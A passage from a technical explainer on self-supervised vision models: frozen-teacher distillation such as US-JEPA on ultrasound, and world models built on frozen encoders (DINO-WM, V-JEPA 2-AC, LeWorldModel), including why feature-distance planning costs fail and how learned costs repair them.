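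Ultrasound is a useful test outside everyday video because its images are full of speckle, a grainy noise that a pixel-reconstruction model can waste capacity on. In *US-JEPA*, Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues (2026) applied SALT's second stage to 5.1 million ultrasound frames from 50 public datasets. They froze URFM, the public ultrasound model with the best overall results in their comparison, rather than a mediocre teacher. URFM had been distilled from BiomedCLIP, a general medical model. The student had the same architecture as URFM, and the team tested both with linear probes on eight tasks whose datasets were not in the student's training set. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. The table also includes a copy of URFM that the team trained from scratch on the student's data.

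| Task | Frozen URFM teacher | URFM retrained on the student's data | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver masses | 69.5 | 72.1 | 69.6 |
| Breast tumours | 72.7 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| Organ recognition | 92.7 | 93.6 | 90.8 |
| Fatty liver | 71.8 | 89.9 | 82.5 |
| Gallbladder lesions | 55.4 | 62.9 | 67.0 |
| Ovarian tumours | 41.9 | 45.9 | 52.2 |
| Lung disease | 92.1 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| Thyroid nodules | 78.1 | 71.0 | 73.1 |

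The student beat its teacher on six tasks, though by only 0.1 on liver masses. Results from the retrained URFM, a fairer baseline, show that better data explain some of these gains. The retrained URFM beat the student by more than seven points on fatty liver, so the student's result on that task is not evidence for the training method. The student beat the retrained URFM on five of the eight tasks.

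The training data probably also explain the student's worst result, which was on thyroid nodules. Thyroid images made up 44.2% of URFM's original training set but only 5.2% of the student's. The retrained URFM lost seven points on this task and the student lost five. The student may have kept some of what the original teacher learned about thyroids, but its loss was only two points smaller.

Radhachandran and colleagues also trained an I-JEPA with a moving-average teacher on the same data. This model scored below the student on seven tasks, including by 22 points on ovarian tumours. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because URFM already had knowledge from its own earlier training.

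The student handled blur better than its teacher, URFM, but was much more sensitive to loss of contrast. When the team blurred the lung images heavily, URFM's score fell from 92.1 to 41.8 and the student's from 93.1 to 69.5. On the gallbladder images, the strongest loss of contrast reduced URFM's score by 6% and the student's by 47%. The student's resistance to blur may not come from predicting features, because the team blurred some of the images during its training.

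### Feature targets and answer targets

One reason for these results is that the student can't just repeat the teacher's computation. The teacher receives the whole clip and the student only a small part, so the student has to infer what is hidden. With squared distance, as the conditional-mean formula showed, the student's features must keep everything in the visible part that helps to predict the average target. This is a minimum requirement, so they can also contain more information than the teacher's features. For example, if a clip shows a hand moving towards a hidden cup, the student can better predict the teacher's features for the cup, even crude ones, by representing the hand and the direction it is moving. This would explain how a student could learn about motion from a teacher trained on photographs. The student won't necessarily improve on the teacher, though, because if it can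 predict the target by interpolation, it doesn't have to learn anything more.

The other reason is that features, unlike labels, don't name the classes. Suppose a teacher separates dogs from cats perfectly but swaps their labels. A student trained to match those labels gets every picture wrong. If the target is instead a feature that is 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, the student learns to output the same values, and a probe trained later with true labels learns that high values mean "cat". The probe's accuracy is 100%, and it would be the same if the two values were swapped. A probe can correct any consistent distortion of the features as long as the classes remain easy to separate, but it can't restore a distinction that the features have lost.

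Random networks, whose outputs contain no answers, can be useful teachers outside images too. *LingSante-Pulse* (2026) trains an encoder for physiological signals to predict the features of random networks. The researchers froze the encoder at three stages of training and drew 128 random networks that it had not been trained on. They then fitted a simple regression from the encoder's features to each new network's outputs and tested it on different patients. The score, which they call prediction skill, rose from 0.327 early in training to 0.570 at the end. The encoder had therefore learned something about pulse signals in general, not just the peculiarities of its training networks.

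Features also contain far more information per example than pseudo-labels. One clip gives SALT's student more than a million target values (about 1,400 hidden patches with 1,024 numbers each), while a pseudo-label gives only one class. If some of the features are poor, the student can still learn from the others, whereas a wrong pseudo-label leaves it with nothing correct from the teacher for that clip. A student trained on pseudo-labels can sometimes beat its teacher too, even though its loss rewards repeating the teacher's mistakes.

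### What probe scores can't show about copied errors

SALT's results don't show that students avoid their teachers' mistakes. The teacher never classified a clip during the student's training, so there were no wrong answers to copy. The accuracies reported for the teacher and student come from separate probes, each trained on that model's features with true labels.

The scores also don't show which clips each probe got wrong. On Something-Something-v2 with a single clip, the probe on the ViT-L teacher was wrong 33.8% of the time and the probe on its ViT-L student 28.7%. The teacher's probe could have missed all of the clips that the student's probe missed, or none of them. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two probes clip by clip. They would also need students of other teachers as a control, because some clips are hard for any model.

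The study's physics tests come closer to showing what happens without a probe. Each test pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as one in which an object vanishes. The predictor forecasts the teacher's features for the coming frames, and surprise is measured as the distance between the forecast and the teacher's actual features. Surprise should be higher for the impossible video. Averaged over three benchmarks, SALT's accuracy was 61.2% for ViT-B, 66.1% for ViT-L and 70.7% for ViT-H, while V-JEPA 2, trained on the same data, reached 61.7%, 69.1% and 71.2%. SALT therefore scored lower at every size, although it had led on the probe benchmarks. Li and colleagues don't establish why, but the quality of the teacher's features directly affects the result here. If the teacher's features were almost the same with and without the object, measured surprise would be low when the object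 vanished, even if the student predicted those features perfectly.

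## How is a world model built on a frozen encoder?

In a world model built on a frozen encoder, the encoder is already trained and only the predictor learns. The encoder is the teacher because its features are the targets, and the predictor is the student. The encoder's features are also the predictor's inputs, so the predictor never receives pixels and can't use anything the encoder leaves out. In SALT, the student is itself an encoder, and the predictor serves mainly to train it. That student could learn things from the video that its teacher had missed.

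### Training the predictor

The training data are recordings of a robot or a simulated agent. Each recording is a series of camera frames $o_1, o_2, \dots$ with the action $a_t$ that followed each frame, and it needs no labels or rewards. The frozen encoder $E$ turns every frame into features, $z_t = E(o_t)$. The predictor $P$ takes these features and the action, and its target is the features of the next frame:

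$$L = \lVert P(z_t, a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

$P$ usually receives several recent frames and actions, because a single frame doesn't show how fast things are moving. Training changes only the weights of $P$.

To look more than one step ahead, the predictor has to work from its own output. It starts with the features of the current frame, $\hat z_0 = E(o_0)$, and then computes

$$\hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

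again and again. This is called a rollout. Any error in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

### Choosing actions

The user specifies a task with a picture of the desired result, $o_g$, and the same encoder turns it into the goal features $z_g = E(o_g)$. The cost of a plan of $T$ actions is the distance between the predicted end state and the goal:

$$C(a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

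The planner looks for a plan with a low cost, usually by the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a number of random plans from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Roll out each plan with the predictor and compute its cost.
3. Keep the plans with the lowest costs, and move the distribution to their mean and spread.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and use the final mean as the plan.

The robot carries out some or all of the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again from that picture. Engineers call this model predictive control.

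For example, suppose that a frame's features are just two numbers, the positions of a pusher and a block on a line. The predictor has learned that an action moves the pusher by that amount, and that the pusher can't pass through the block but pushes it along. The pusher starts at 0 and the block at 1, and in the goal picture both are at 2. The planner draws four plans of two actions each:

| Plan | Actions | Predicted pusher | Predicted block | Cost |
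|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.56 |
| C | −0.8, 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 6.29 |
| D | 0.4, 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.08 |

If the planner keeps the best two, A and D, the new mean is a move of 0.7 followed by one of 0.9, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.5. This mean plan has a cost of 0.32, compared with an average of 2.66 for the first four plans, so the next round starts from a much better plan. The planner, which has no rule about touching the block, rejects B and C because the predictor forecasts that the block will stay where it is.

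### DINO-WM

The systems described here follow the design in *DINO-WM*, which Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested in six simulated environments. Their encoder was DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, which produced 196 patch vectors of 384 numbers for each frame. They trained the predictor, which had about 19 million weights, separately for each environment on between 1,000 and 18,500 recordings. In the simpler environments, most of the recordings showed random actions.

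Four of the environments have a clear measure of success. The agent has to steer a ball through a maze (Maze), go through a door into another room (Wall), move a two-joint arm into a given pose (Reach), or push a T-shaped block to a given position (PushT). The team also replaced the DINOv2 patch vectors with other frozen features, and compared the results with DreamerV3, a world model that trains its own encoder. The table gives success rates over 50 trials, so one trial changes a rate by two percentage points.

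| Features | Maze | Wall | Reach | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, one vector per frame | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M (trained on videos of people handling objects) | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| DreamerV3's own encoder | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |

DreamerV3 normally also learns from rewards, which the team withheld, so its scores here may understate what it can do. The rows for frozen features are a cleaner comparison, and the first two even come from the same network. All the frozen features are good enough for the maze, but only the patch vectors work well on the other three tasks. Zhou and colleagues think a single vector for the whole picture loses objects' exact positions, which matter most when one object has to push another.

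A predictor can fail to learn anything useful even when its target is stable. During training, DINO-WM's predictor processes several frames at once, and a mask stops it from using later frames to predict earlier ones. Without the mask, success on PushT fell from 92% to 8% for a model with a history of three frames. That model could find its targets among its inputs during training, but future frames weren't available during planning.

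Replanning also matters. When the agent carried out its whole plan without observing the environment again, success fell from 98% to 80% in the maze and from 96% to 74% on Wall, but only from 90% to 86% on PushT. The model succeeded 82% of the time with walls and doors in new places but only 34% of the time with blocks of new shapes, though no other model in the comparison exceeded 18% on those blocks.

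### Learning from video without actions

Recordings that include actions are much scarcer than ordinary video, so Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Features*, trained a predictor in two stages. Their model, DINO-world, again uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder. In the first stage, the predictor learned to forecast the features of future frames in about 66 million web videos, with no information about actions. The largest predictor had 1.1 billion weights, far more than the encoder. In the second stage, the team added layers that take in the action. These layers had no effect at first, so the predictor began this stage making the same forecasts as before.

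The researchers tested the second stage on DINO-WM's recordings with a smaller predictor, over 512 episodes per environment and without replanning:

| Predictor | PushT | Wall | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 46.9% | 87.1% | 59.4% |
| Pretrained, only the action layers trained | 49.4% | 91.1% | 61.6% |
| Pretrained, all layers trained | 59.4% | 93.8% | 68.7% |

Pretraining on web video helped in all three environments, although these simple simulations look nothing like most web video. The gain was largest on PushT, and most of it appeared only when the team trained the whole predictor.

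The first stage also shows how one encoder can serve several purposes. The team trained a simple classifier to label the regions of a picture from DINOv2's features, then applied it, unchanged, to the features that DINO-world predicted for about half a second later. On VSPW, a set of everyday videos, the classifier's labels scored 52.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions when it used the real features of the present frame, and 47.0 when it used the predicted ones. Reusing the last frame's features as the prediction scored 42.1, and COSMOS, a 12-billion-weight model that generates future frames as pixels, scored 40.7. The classifier works on predicted features because the predictor was trained to match the same DINOv2 features that the classifier learned from.

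### From simulation to a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied the design to a real robot. They froze the one-billion-weight version of their video encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million weights on top. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The recordings include failed attempts, and the predictor was given no information about which task a person was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded. Each clip lasts four seconds and has 16 frames. An action consists of seven numbers, which describe the changes in the gripper's position (three), its orientation (three) and how far it is open (one). The predictor also receives the gripper's current state.

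The loss has two parts, both of which use absolute distance. The first averages the error of the 15 one-step predictions in a clip, each of which starts from real features. The second makes the predictor take two steps in a row, using its own first prediction as input for the second, and compares the result with the real features of the third frame:

$$L = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15} \lVert \hat z_{k+1} - z_{k+1} \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat z_3^{\text{rollout}} - z_3 \rVert_1$$

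The second part prepares the predictor for planning, when most of its inputs are its own imperfect outputs. The planner works as in DINO-WM, except that it measures absolute distance to the goal and the robot takes only one action before planning again.

The researchers ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories without training it on data from either one. The tasks were reaching for a point, grasping, and picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents planning with unfamiliar objects in new environments as one of the model's main abilities. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026), an outside test on recordings of a different robot, found that the released model could pick out the recorded actions for a target one step ahead, but did little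 better than chance for a target ten steps ahead.

Planning of this kind needs features that describe each part of the picture accurately, but V-JEPA 2's training loss covered only the hidden patches. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) also applies the loss to the visible patches, and to several middle layers of the encoder as well as the last (TechTalks, *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward*, 2026). This pushes every patch vector to represent what is at its own place and time. When Alrasheed and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on five frozen encoders, V-JEPA 2.1 gave the most consistent results, ranking in the top two in all three of their comparisons while the order of the other encoders changed.

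### What the encoder leaves out

Suppose the encoder gives the same features to two different scenes, such as a cube and the same cube turned by 20 degrees. The predictor then receives the same input for both. If the goal is a picture of the turned cube, the original cube's features already match it, so the planner would register the task as finished before the robot had moved. More training can't fix this, because the training loss doesn't depend on the difference between the scenes.

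*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trained probes to estimate physical quantities from DINOv2's features in a simulation where a robot arm moves a cube. The estimates had a correlation of 0.998 with the true values for the cube's position, but only 0.30 for its rotation about the vertical axis. A predictor trained on these features could reach a very low loss and still be of little use for turning the cube to a given angle.

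### Averaged futures

A second problem arises when the same situation can continue in several ways. With squared distance, the best prediction is the average of the possible targets, by the earlier conditional-mean formula, and this average may not match the features of any real scene. If a car at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time, the best prediction is halfway between the features of the two outcomes.

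Absolute distance, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, doesn't solve the problem, because the prediction that minimizes it on average takes the median of each coordinate separately. If three futures are equally likely and their features are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is 0 in every coordinate, so the best prediction is (0, 0, 0), which matches none of them.

Knowing the action removes much of this uncertainty. In a simulated maze, the current state and the action determine nearly everything that happens next, so DINO-WM's tests involve little uncertainty. It matters more in web video, where people and vehicles move independently. Baldassarre and colleagues found that DINO-world's predicted features became blurrier as it predicted further ahead and the future became less certain. On Cityscapes, a set of driving videos, all of its forecasts became inaccurate as the interval approached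 one second. They suggest sampling one possible future instead, but leave this for later work.

Some newer models predict a probability distribution over future features rather than a single vector. *VJEPA* (2026) does this for world models in general. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does it to choose actions, though with a moving-average teacher instead of a frozen one. Neither approach depends on whether the encoder is frozen, because the loss causes averaging over possible futures in any predictor that has to give a single answer.

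### Training the encoder as well

The alternative to a frozen encoder is to train the encoder and the predictor together on the robot's own recordings. The encoder can then learn to represent whatever the task's physics depends on, but the targets change during training and the features can collapse. Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel prevents this with LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

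Here $\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$ is the penalty for a batch of features $Z$, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. Gradients from both terms update the encoder. The whole model has 15 million weights, trains on one GPU in a few hours, and represents each frame as a single vector of 192 numbers.

The next table compares the models on the tasks they share. PLDM is an earlier world model that also trains its own encoder, using a seven-term loss. Maes and colleagues' results are averages over three training runs.

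| Model | Tested by | Maze | Wall | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Zhou and colleagues | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| DINO-WM, no replanning | Zhou and colleagues | 80% | 74% | 86% |
| DINO-world, no replanning | Baldassarre and colleagues | 68.7% | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| DINO-WM | Maes and colleagues | – | – | 92.0% |
| PLDM | Maes and colleagues | – | – | 78.0% |
| LeWorldModel | Maes and colleagues | – | – | 96.0% |

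LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM on PushT amounts to two of the 50 test cases. Its success rate fell from 96% to 78% when the predictor was trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), and to 87% with a larger predictor. These effects are much bigger than the four-point lead, so the result shows that a small encoder trained from scratch can match DINOv2 on this task, but not that it is better. In the other environments, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on a version of Reach, slightly worse on moving the cube, and worse on Two-Room, a simple task similar to Wall.

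LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. On PushT, a single search tries 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, and each plan takes five predictions, which makes 45,000 in total. LeWorldModel uses one vector per frame where DINO-WM uses about 200, so it plans in less than a second, up to 48 times faster. A frozen encoder with one vector per frame could be about as fast, but DINOv2's single vector reached a success rate of only 44% on PushT in Zhou and colleagues' tests. One vector is therefore enough if the encoder learns it for the task, but DINOv2's general-purpose vector leaves out too much.

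It is less clear how much robot data a frozen encoder saves. V-JEPA 2-AC needed only 62 hours, but DINO-WM's success on PushT rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500, so the predictor still needs a lot of data. LeWorldModel did just as well with about 18,500 recordings and no pretraining. If DINOv2's pretraining saves data, the advantage should appear with a few hundred or a thousand recordings, but the published comparison doesn't cover that range.

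DINO-WM's results have held up reasonably well in other studies. Maes and colleagues' model reached 92% on PushT, close to the original 90%, without readings of the agent's own position, but the two teams share an author, Yann LeCun. Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), a separate group, report in *EV-WM* that their DINO-WM-style model reached 90% in the maze with random targets, compared with the original 98%. Adding a check on task progress raised this to 94%. DINO-world's 59.4% on PushT is much lower than DINO-WM's 86% without replanning, and the studies don't explain the gap. Baldassarre and colleagues' results therefore show that pretraining on video helps their own predictor, but not that it produces a better planner than DINO-WM.

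The outside evidence on LeWorldModel concerns its stability. Maes and colleagues got similar results in their three runs on PushT, but some of Sun and colleagues' runs with LeWorldModel and INTACT collapsed.

Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel does poorly on Two-Room because the scene is too simple to fill the high-dimensional Gaussian that the penalty requires. LeWorldModel planned worse than DINO-WM there even though a linear probe recovered the agent's position more accurately from LeWorldModel's features (a correlation of 0.996) than from DINOv2's (0.82). A lack of information about the agent's position therefore doesn't explain the worse planning.

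## When does closeness in the encoder's feature space mislead a planner?

LeWorldModel's trouble with Two-Room suggests that informative features are not enough for planning. A planner that ranks plans by feature distance to the goal can rank them wrongly if the encoder has lost something the task depends on, the predictor forecasts the wrong outcome, or the distance gives the wrong weight to information in the features.

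Two tests help to separate these faults. If a probe can estimate the block's position accurately from the features, the encoder hasn't lost it. If planning still fails when a simulator computes the exact outcome of every plan, the predictor isn't the cause. Once both are ruled out, the remaining possible causes are the distance and a search too weak to find good plans.

### Targets beyond the end of the plan

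Alrasheed and colleagues trained predictors on five frozen encoders (V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, DINOv2, VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism) for Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. To find out how far ahead feature distance is useful, they compared five steps from a recording of a successful attempt with 100 random five-step alternatives. They rolled out each sequence with the predictor and scored it by the smallest distance between the predicted features and those of a later frame in the recording. They called the ranking reliable if, on average, at most 10 of the random sequences scored better than the recorded one.

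The ranking was reliable for targets up to five steps ahead with three of the encoders, and up to ten with DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.1, but the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. With V-JEPA 2.1 and a target 20 steps ahead, about 33 of the 100 random sequences beat the recorded one. On the drawer-closing task, about 75 did, which is worse than chance.

A predictor with 81 times as many weights made better forecasts but didn't extend this range, whereas longer rollouts did. When the predictor looked ahead all 20 steps, the recorded action sequence beat every random one, so the features and forecasts were still good enough to recognize good actions. The difficulty came from comparing a state five steps ahead with a goal 20 steps ahead. Random sequences are easy to beat, however, and the encoders differed when the recorded actions were compared with altered copies of themselves. Even with the longer rollout,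 about 13% of the copies beat the original with V-JEPA 2.1, and 35% did with VideoPrism.

The team then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and again used five-step plans. Success on 16 tasks was 92% when the targets were five steps ahead and 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. Neither an encoder nor wrong forecasts can explain this drop, because the planner didn't use an encoder and the simulator's forecasts were correct. The simulator supplied the true positions of the hand and the object and the opening of the gripper, and the cost was the straight-line distance between these numbers and their target values.

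With V-JEPA 2.1 and a learned predictor, success was 76% for targets five steps ahead and 40% for targets twenty steps ahead. The learned parts may therefore explain some of the failures at five steps, but hardly any of the additional failures at twenty. Features can even work better than true coordinates. On eight of the tasks, with targets twenty steps ahead, the learned model succeeded in 17% of episodes and the simulator with true distances in 4%.

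True distances can mislead a planner because progress often requires a detour. To pull a drawer open, the gripper may first have to move away from its final position to reach the handle. If a plan ends during the detour, the planner ranks it below a plan that keeps the gripper still. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) gives the same explanation and finds that, on every task it studied, planning straight towards the final goal worked less well the farther away the goal was.

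### Distances that level off

The same problem occurs when the encoder isn't frozen. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel on Two-Room. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

The predictor was accurate enough. Even 75 steps ahead, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. The encoder had kept the agent's position too, since a linear probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Singh then compared the true distance between pairs of positions with the distance between their features:

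| True distance | Mean feature distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Suppose the agent is 130 units from the goal, and one plan would bring it to 90 units while another would take it to 200. By the averages in the table, the feature distances are 20.6 and 19.9 respectively, so the planner would choose the plan that moves away from the goal. Consistent with this, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started in 26 of the 37 failed episodes.

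Raw pixels show why a distance might level off. Once a ball's positions in two pictures no longer overlap, moving them farther apart doesn't change any more pixels. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) makes a more general argument by expanding the average squared distance between frames $k$ steps apart. In the simplest case, where the mean and variance of the features stay the same over time,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{t+k} - z_t \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_t, z_{t+k})$$

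with the variance and covariance summed over the coordinates. As the frames get farther apart, their features become less related, the covariance approaches zero, and the squared distance levels off at twice the variance. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty pushes each of its 192 numbers towards a variance of 1. If it succeeds, the squared distance levels off at 384 and the distance itself at about 19.6, close to the plateau in Singh's table.

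Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, found the same weakness in a maze with six ways of representing a picture: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP, V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel's encoder and raw pixels. They took pairs of neighbouring positions and checked how often the one with the shorter route to the goal was also closer to the goal in the representation. They measured routes in hops, each at most about as long as a typical five-step move. One hop from the goal, distance in the representation ordered 85% to 98% of the pairs correctly, depending on the representation. Six hops away, this fell to 52% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Raw pixels did no better or worse than the learned features, so neither freezing nor any particular training method can be the sole cause.

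Singh kept the encoder and predictor fixed and improved planning by changing only the function the planner minimized. When the planner compared the positions that the probe read from the features, success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. It reached 98% when the planner instead used a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded frames. This network measured spatial distance less accurately than the probe, but its estimates reflected the wall. For pairs of positions equally far apart, its estimates were 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the squared feature distance was 4% lower.

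The study covers one simple environment, with a single training run for each model. It does include the original LeWorldModel weights. With those, the probe raised success from 14% to 70%, but the learned cost raised it only to 34%. Singh's explanation is that the original predictor was less accurate, so its outputs looked less like the features of real frames, and the learned cost handled such inputs badly.

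### When the hand outweighs the object

Feature distance can also mislead a planner near the goal if it depends mostly on the wrong part of the image. Sakib and colleagues tested this with JEPA-WM, a world model built on frozen DINOv2 patch features, in nine Meta-World tasks that involve moving an object. Moving only the robot's hand by 5 cm changed the planner's cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as placing only the object just far enough off target to fail the task.

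A linear probe could still locate the object from the same encoder features, with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the tolerance for success. But the planner's objective adds up differences over the whole picture, and the robot, which filled about half of it, accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance.

For example, suppose that leaving the block off target adds 1 to the cost and a hand error of 5 cm adds 8, a ratio within the measured range. The planner compares two plans:

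| Plan | Block | Hand | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Just off target | Exactly as in the goal picture | 1 |
| B | On target | 5 cm from its place in the goal picture | 8 |

The planner chooses A, although only B completes the task. A plan that got both right would score 0, better than A or B, but random sampling may never produce one. If it doesn't, the search narrows around plans like A.

The team tested the effect on planning in six of the tasks, with 12 episodes each. A simulator computed the exact outcome of every plan, so prediction errors couldn't cause failures. The planner solved none of the 72 episodes when its target was the final goal picture, though it solved 96% of episodes in a control task that required only moving the arm. When the researchers changed only the target, to the frame 20 steps ahead in a recording of the same episode, the planner solved 65 of the 72.

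In the example, such a frame might show the hand halfway through its push. The block is in the way, so the robot has to push it to get its hand there. The right plan therefore scores better, even with a distance that mostly measures the hand.

The 65 successes are an upper limit, because the frames came from a solution to the same episode the planner was trying to solve. Sakib and colleagues' method, Graph Anchors, takes its nearby targets from the world model's training recordings instead. It links similar frames into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal, and aims at a frame a few moves along that path. With LeWorldModel, this raised success from 13% to 85% for goals 200 steps away in a medium-sized maze, and from 5% to 71% for goals 150 steps away in PushT. The PushT result required a penalty for jumping from one recording to another. Without it, success was 30%, because the path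 often skipped the pushes that would move the block.

Nearby targets don't help if the predictor is inaccurate. On Two-Room, using nearby targets raised a DINO-WM model's success rate from 70% to 95%. In the medium-sized maze, the same type of model succeeded only 20% of the time because it couldn't reliably reach targets even six moves away. Prediction errors also limited planning on Meta-World, where the team trained a new cost that scored the distance from the hand to the object before contact and from the object to its target afterwards. Planning with this cost solved 68% of episodes when it used exact outcomes, but almost none when it used the learned predictor, which didn't predict contact precisely enough.

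### Learning a better cost

The most direct test of a repair for a frozen encoder comes from Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*. They kept an I-JEPA encoder and its predictor frozen and added a small network, called an adapter, only where the planner computes the cost. The adapter transforms the predicted and goal features before the planner compares them. It initially leaves the features unchanged, so the planner starts with the ordinary distance.

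That distance works well close to the goal, so the first practice runs start there. For two frames from a successful run, the adapter learns to give the later frame a lower cost:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m + c_{\text{later}} - c_{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

The loss is zero once the later frame's cost is lower than the earlier frame's by at least the margin $m$. The improved cost then guides new runs from farther away, and this repeats until the starting positions cover the whole space. Training the adapter doesn't require knowing where the walls are or how long the best route is.

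In DotWall, where a ball has to pass through a doorway between two rooms, success on 50 test cases with goals not used in training rose from 54% to 98%. When start and goal were in different rooms, successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%. Since the adapter received only the frozen features, those features must already have contained information that the original distance did not reflect.

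The DotWall adapter also improved the cost when the wall and doorway were in new places. It ordered 85.8% of pairs of positions correctly by the length of their route to the goal, up from 71.9%, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos didn't test planning in the new layouts. Their method also needs many practice runs, 6,121 in DotWall, and a signal that shows whether each run succeeded. A ball's position has only two coordinates, and covering all the starting positions could take far more runs for a robot with many joints and several objects.

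A planner's cost function can also be learned from existing recordings. The method in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) keeps the encoder and predictor fixed and trains a small network to estimate the number of steps between two frames, much as Singh did. Its training label is the same whichever frame comes first. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) points out that reachability has a direction, which such a label doesn't capture. For instance, a robot may be able to push a block into a corner but not get it out again.

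A better planning objective can make the choice of search method less important. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), most planners that used a learned estimate of the remaining effort solved nearly every case in Two-Room, despite very different search methods and computing budgets.

### Removing irrelevant differences

A frozen encoder's features also include details irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the background. If the background changes after training, it can disturb both the predictions and the distance to the goal. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a second encoder on top of the frozen one to filter out such details. The second encoder is based on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards and the same future behaviour. *JEPA-Bisim* drops the reward condition because these world models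 train without rewards.

The second encoder turns each patch's 384 DINOv2 features into 32 numbers. For two states with new features $w$ and $w'$, part of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{bisim}} = \mathbb{E}\big(\lVert w - w' \rVert - \gamma\,\lVert \hat w_{\text{next}} - \hat w'_{\text{next}} \rVert\big)^2$$

where $\hat w_{\text{next}}$ and $\hat w'_{\text{next}}$ are the predicted next states and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Two pictures of the same maze with different backgrounds should therefore get similar features, because the ball moves in the same way in both.

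This loss makes collapse a risk again. With exact predictions, only a constant encoder could reduce it to zero, because zero loss would require the largest distance between any two states, $D$, to be at most $\gamma D$. That is possible only if $D$ is zero. Toso and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the features varied. They apply it selectively because DINOv2's features vary most along a direction that mainly reflects the background.

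In the maze, DINO-WM succeeded 80% of the time with the original background, and its success rate fell by a relative 21.5% on average under five visual changes. The new model started at 78% and rose by a relative 3.1%, or about one of the 50 test cases. On PushT, with only 1,000 training samples, the model with the filter succeeded 36% of the time with the original background, compared with 48% for DINO-WM. Under the visual changes, it averaged about 33%, compared with about 25% for DINO-WM.

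### An unexplained failure

Changing the distance measure cannot recover detail that the features don't contain. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, studied a cube-stacking task in which the robot's hand must finish within 2 cm of the right place. A linear probe estimated the hand's position with a median error of 3.1 cm from the small DINOv2 encoder's features, 2.1 cm from the large one's and 4.0 cm from V-JEPA 2's. They used one vector per frame, which may explain why these estimates are less accurate than the object positions that Sakib and colleagues read from DINOv2's patch vectors.

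Hara and Suzuki added a training loss that required a linear layer to recover the hand's true position from the model's features, including the predicted ones. They discarded the layer after training, so the planner and its cost stayed the same. Because the encoder was frozen, the loss mainly affected the predictor. It raised success from 32.0% to 39.1% with the small DINOv2 encoder, and by 3.6 percentage points with the large one. Supervising only the objects' positions, however, lowered success with the small encoder by 7.7 points.

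With frozen V-JEPA 2, supervising the hand had the opposite effect. The error in reading its position from the predicted features fell from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. (The predictor also received the hand's measured position as an input, which probably explains why both errors are smaller than the 4.0 cm from the image features alone.)

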